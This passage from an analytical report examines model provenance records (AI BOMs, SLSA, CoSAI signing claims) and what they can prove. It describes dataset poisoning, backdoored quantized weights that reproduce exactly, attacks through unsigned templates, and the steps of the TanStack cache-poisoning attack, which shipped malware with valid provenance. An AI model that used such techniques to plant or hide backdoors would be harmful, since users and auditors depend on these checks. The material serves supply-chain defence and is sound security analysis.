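The documents differ in who fills them in as well as in what they contain:

| Record | Information on data and parents | Who vouches for it | What a user can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | A description, often vague about data | The publisher | Usually only where it was published |
| AI BOM | A structured list with sources and other details | Whoever writes it, usually the producer | The author, if signed; the components, if it gives digests and the user has copies |
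| SLSA provenance | Inputs to the training job, with digests | The training platform, from level 2 | The signature, the platform and the digests, but not whether the list is complete |
| Dependency record | How one outside artifact came in | The organization that brought it in | The signature, from level 2, and any attestations the record refers to |
| Training-data commitment | Answers about individual items | The trainer | Whether an item is in the committed set, but not whether the trainer used that set |

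Tan and colleagues say that claims about a model's data and code are rarely cryptographically tied to the model. ralphbean points out that AI BOMs and SLSA provenance can both be signed attestations in the in-toto format. Signing an AI BOM this way would show who wrote it and which model it describes, but the publisher could still have left out a dataset. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature, and can withdraw some of that trust if a claim proves false. This works better for mistakes that outsiders can discover, and an omitted dataset is hard to discover.

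SLSA provenance has an advantage here when a hardened platform records the inputs, but that comes from the platform rather than the format. Such a platform could generate an AI BOM just as well, though it couldn't observe how the lab acquired its data or whether the lab had permission to use it.

In his 2025 talks, Maruseac treats the documents as complementary. OpenSSF (2025) lists a June talk by Maruseac and Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer on extending model signing to datasets and other files. Maruseac gave the talk again in July, as *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025), at SciPy, a conference on scientific computing in Python. In the abstract, he proposes putting the integrity information for all these files in a single manifest. He would then merge signatures, model cards, SLSA provenance and AI BOMs, so that people could use GUAC to find out which datasets went into a model. This proposal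 is broader than footnote 13, which suggested that SLSA and model cards made a separate ML-BOM unnecessary. He doesn't say in the abstract which document users should believe if the provenance and the AI BOM list different datasets.

Maruseac's slides in OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025), from a September event, focus on signing. Marcela Melara of Intel covered lineage, including which dataset a model was trained on and whether training started from a legitimate version of the foundation model. She proposed a cryptographically verifiable graph of a model's ancestry, based on trusted hardware.

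Another option is to put the information in the signature itself. Maruseac co-wrote a June 2025 OpenSSF post that described plans to add training data sources, the hardware used and other metadata to the OMS format. ralphbean opposes expanding the format to hold information that other attestations can represent better. ralphbean's position seems more practical, because otherwise a publisher who found a mistake in the list of data sources would have to sign the whole model again.

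Governments have mostly supported bills of materials. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and their dependencies, including data. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries supported the idea in a vision statement in 2025 and in guidelines in 2026. Labs may therefore face requests for AI BOMs whatever they think of footnote 13. It would probably be best for the training platform to record the digest of every dataset and parent model in SLSA provenance. The lab could then generate the AI BOM from that record and add what the platform cannot observe, such as licenses and how the lab collected the data.

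## What provenance can and cannot justify

CoSAI's 2025 paper, which Maruseac edited with John Stone, Daniel Rohrer, Danilo Tommasina and Yassine Ilmi, recommends the claimant model. Producers sign claims about a model, and each consumer decides whose claims to believe. CoSAI describes three kinds of claim, all of which end "as attested by identity A". (This A is a signer, not the parent model A from the earlier example.) For model B, the lab might sign:

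- **An integrity claim:** B has this digest.
- **A provenance claim:** the lab made B by fine-tuning model A on dataset D with framework F.
- **A property claim:** B reached a certain score on a named benchmark.

After a company decides to trust the lab and verifies the signature, it checks the contents against its own policy, which might rule out certain datasets or file formats. CoSAI prefers this arrangement because consumers can react quickly to a compromise without waiting for a formal system to respond.

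The integrity claim is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can hash B and compare the result with the claim. For the other two, the signature mostly shows that the lab made the claim, such as that B learned from D, rather than that the claim is true. This is still useful, because the lab can't later deny having made it.

CoSAI also sets out three maturity levels for organizations that adopt signing. At level 1, a signature ties the model's bytes to its creator. At level 2, chains of signatures link the model to its dependencies, such as datasets and parent models. At level 3, signed records describe how the producer developed the model and whether it complies with rules, and software checks these records against policy. These levels describe how much the claims cover, whereas SLSA's build levels grade how hard provenance is to forge. A lab could therefore reach CoSAI's level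 3 with claims it could easily have invented.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose researchers discover that someone planted harmful examples in dataset D. By then, another company has fine-tuned B into model C and published provenance for it. A volunteer has also quantized B into model Q, with no provenance. GUAC can join the available records wherever the same digest appears in them, so a search could go as follows:

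1. Look for provenance records that list D's digest in resolvedDependencies. This finds B.
2. Look for records that list B's digest as a dependency. This finds C.
3. Repeat with C's digest, and continue until no new models appear.

In a talk abstract, Maruseac and Patel (2024) propose starting from a model that misbehaves, for example by telling people to put glue on pizza, tracing the cause, and then looking for other models with the same problem. They call the set of affected models the "blast radius". Maruseac and Wickens (2025) suggest running such searches before anyone deploys the models, and they present their talk as groundwork for this. Neither abstract reports a test on real models.

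The search misses Q, although Q may have inherited the same bad behavior as B. It also misses a model whose maker reformatted D before training, unless a record links the new version to the old one. If a training script downloaded D during the run, D could be missing from an otherwise valid level 3 record. Model A doesn't appear either, but that clears A only if its record is complete. An incident team would do better to sort its models into three groups: those with D in their records, those with complete records that don't include D, and those with incomplete records or none. The last group would probably be the largest.

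A match does not prove harm. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a program can include a vulnerable library without ever running the vulnerable part. Similarly, a lab might have filtered out the planted examples before training. Investigators can use the search to decide which models to examine first, which could save a lot of time when the chain is long. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, affected programs that had the library as many as twelve layers down in their dependencies.

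### Approvals, copyright, retraining and test results

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose several other uses for these records. One is launch approval, in which a company decides whether to release a product that contains a model. GUAC could gather the model's records in a form that both people and software can read. Automatic policies could also reject an unsuitable dataset or parent model before the company pays for training, rather than at the launch review. Launch approval is among the most convincing uses because one company can require, produce and check the records.

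Copyright checks work similarly. A training platform could accept only datasets that the company has approved, and the provenance would show which ones each job used. But someone still has to determine what each dataset contains and whether the company may train on it. If that person wrongly approves a dataset, the provenance will still show that the company used an approved one.

Finding the models to retrain after a flaw is discovered in framework F takes the same search as before, starting from F's digest. The flaw need not be a security hole, since a bug in a mathematical operation, or in how the framework prepares code for a particular chip, could also affect a model's weights. This use relies less on the lab's honesty than a copyright check does, because few labs have a reason to hide which framework version they used.

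Signed evaluation results could help users who currently have to trust whoever ran the tests. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running evaluations in a trusted execution environment and publishing the scores as attestations. Users could then check that a score belongs to a model's exact weights, but not whether the test measured anything relevant. For example, a signed score on the toxicity benchmark would not have helped users detect PoisonGPT.

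### True records of models that behave badly

A complete and accurate record of how a lab made a model doesn't show that the model behaves well. Maruseac and his co-authors acknowledge this in their papers. The 2024 white paper excludes "the quality of a model's behavior" in its first footnote. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does, and CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

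CoSAI's answer is to add claims about a model's properties, such as test scores, and to use provenance when something goes wrong. If a model turns out to be biased, auditors can trace the bias to the data or training step responsible. This is reasonable when someone has noticed the bad behavior and its cause is visible in the data. But Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A lab could therefore record every dataset correctly, sign the screening results and still release a misaligned model. Provenance would later narrow the search to certain datasets, but not to the examples that caused the problem.

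Even repeating a step exactly may not reveal that a model is harmful. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether outsiders can reproduce quantized models. They point out that an attacker can prepare the original weights so that honest quantization produces a harmful model. Anyone who repeats the quantization will get the same file, so the check will succeed.

CoSAI overstates the benefits for producers when it says that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. A lab could use a signature to help show that someone else altered its model. If the lab's own training caused the failure, the signature would instead help show that the lab released those weights.

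### Valid provenance on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications. They appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and came with valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated workflow on GitHub Actions ran the proposed code without waiting for approval, and gave it access to the project's shared cache.
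2. The code put malicious files in the cache, under the name that the release workflow would later look up.
3. When a maintainer merged unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded these files. They took the workflow's temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The workflow skipped its own publishing step because its tests had failed. The attacker never needed to steal an npm password or a long-lived key.

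SLSA (2026) explains that the attacker also used the token to sign through Sigstore. The resulting attestations correctly named the repository, the workflow and the build service. The malware could spread by stealing credentials and republishing its victims' packages, and it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. Grafana Labs (2026), which makes monitoring software, reported that the TanStack attack had reached it on the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

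The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, called this the first documented npm attack to ship malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. It drew on reports from the security companies Wiz, StepSecurity and Snyk. SLSA's maintainers dispute the label, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 would have ruled out the planted cache files and access to signing credentials. They have an obvious interest in defending their standard, but its published requirements support them here. In its own account, TanStack doesn't claim any build level.

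The provenance showed that the packages came from TanStack's real release workflow. That protects users against an impostor who publishes from a different repository. But it didn't show that the workflow had run only the code TanStack intended, so a user who checked for the expected repository and build service would have accepted the malware. Both workflow runs had ended in failure, which was a clue, but the standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

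A level 3 platform would have blocked this attack's route through the cache, but it can't protect against malicious source code. In June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages and noted that their SLSA provenance was accurate. SLSA's Source Track is meant to address this kind of attack by recording whether a change went through the required review. Users could then refuse packages without evidence of that review.

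The same weakness could affect models, because Sigstore also lets a training workflow sign with a temporary identity. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers called such tokens a double-edged sword, because a compromised workflow can use them to publish every package tied to its repository. Detection might also take longer for models. Outside researchers reported the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, and TanStack admits it was lucky that the malicious code broke its tests. Researchers could also examine a 2.3 MB script in the packages, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights contains no comparable readable code.

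SLSA recommends independent rebuilders as another defense, since they don't share the original build system. Few outsiders can afford to repeat the training of a large model, but quantization is much cheaper. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories, all from one publisher. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one. After they added two missing details (a compiler setting and the exact format of each part of the model), seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a machine with a standard x86 processor. Better records would let outsiders catch a false claim, at least about this step.

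### How many models have records, and who checks them

Provenance helps only if producers create it and users check it. Earlier studies found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and signing is optional, used the hub's signing option. CoSAI says that NVIDIA, which built signing into its release process, has signed every model it published in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Neither figure gives the share of all public models that have a signature in 2026.

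Experience with ordinary software also suggests that publishers won't widely adopt signing if it's optional. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures. But the Python Package Index made them optional and later dropped support, partly because few people used them and many signatures could not be verified. Signing at upload, which Maruseac and his co-authors want hubs to offer, looks more promising than asking each publisher to adopt signing.

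In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a format people often use to run quantized models on their own computers. Of the 198 with a suitable model file, none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, and only 19 named the release of the quantization software. The test was strict, because GGUF has no field for the environment and a repository could correctly name its parent model and still fail. But 148 of the 198 had their original weights and any calibration data publicly available, so for most of them the missing record was the main obstacle to checking the file.

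Signature checking also lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. It found that NVIDIA's signatures showed real adoption by producers, but that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual. KServe usually downloads the model after the cluster's security checks on the software have finished, so those checks don't cover the weights. An existing add-on can verify model signatures, but operators have to specify which workloads it should check.

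Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify models as it downloads them. In his benchmark, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. If the result holds in production, the added time is a weak reason for a serving platform to skip the check.

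### The claim that signing eliminated a risk

CoSAI writes that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. This is close to true if the user knows the right signer and verifies every file just before loading it, and if the hub doesn't also compromise the signer. Signing alone doesn't ensure these conditions.

The signature has to cover everything that affects the model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that developers had left outside the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this. The OMS format supports it, but users would also have to reject any extra files that the hub added.

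The distributor may also change the model openly. CoSAI expects hubs to convert models to new formats and sign claims about the converted files. The hub then becomes a producer, and its signature proves only that the new file came from the hub. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file too. The original lab's signature can't verify the quantized file, because quantization changes the digest.

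A hub could also supply an old version with a genuine signature and a known flaw, or remove the signature, which would go unnoticed if users didn't check for one. Maruseac and his co-authors are more careful about this in other papers. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that users verify models themselves in case the hub is compromised, and Meiklejohn and colleagues say they aim to detect misbehavior because preventing it may be impossible. Signing helps users detect a distributor's changes to a signed model only if they check the signature before loading the model.
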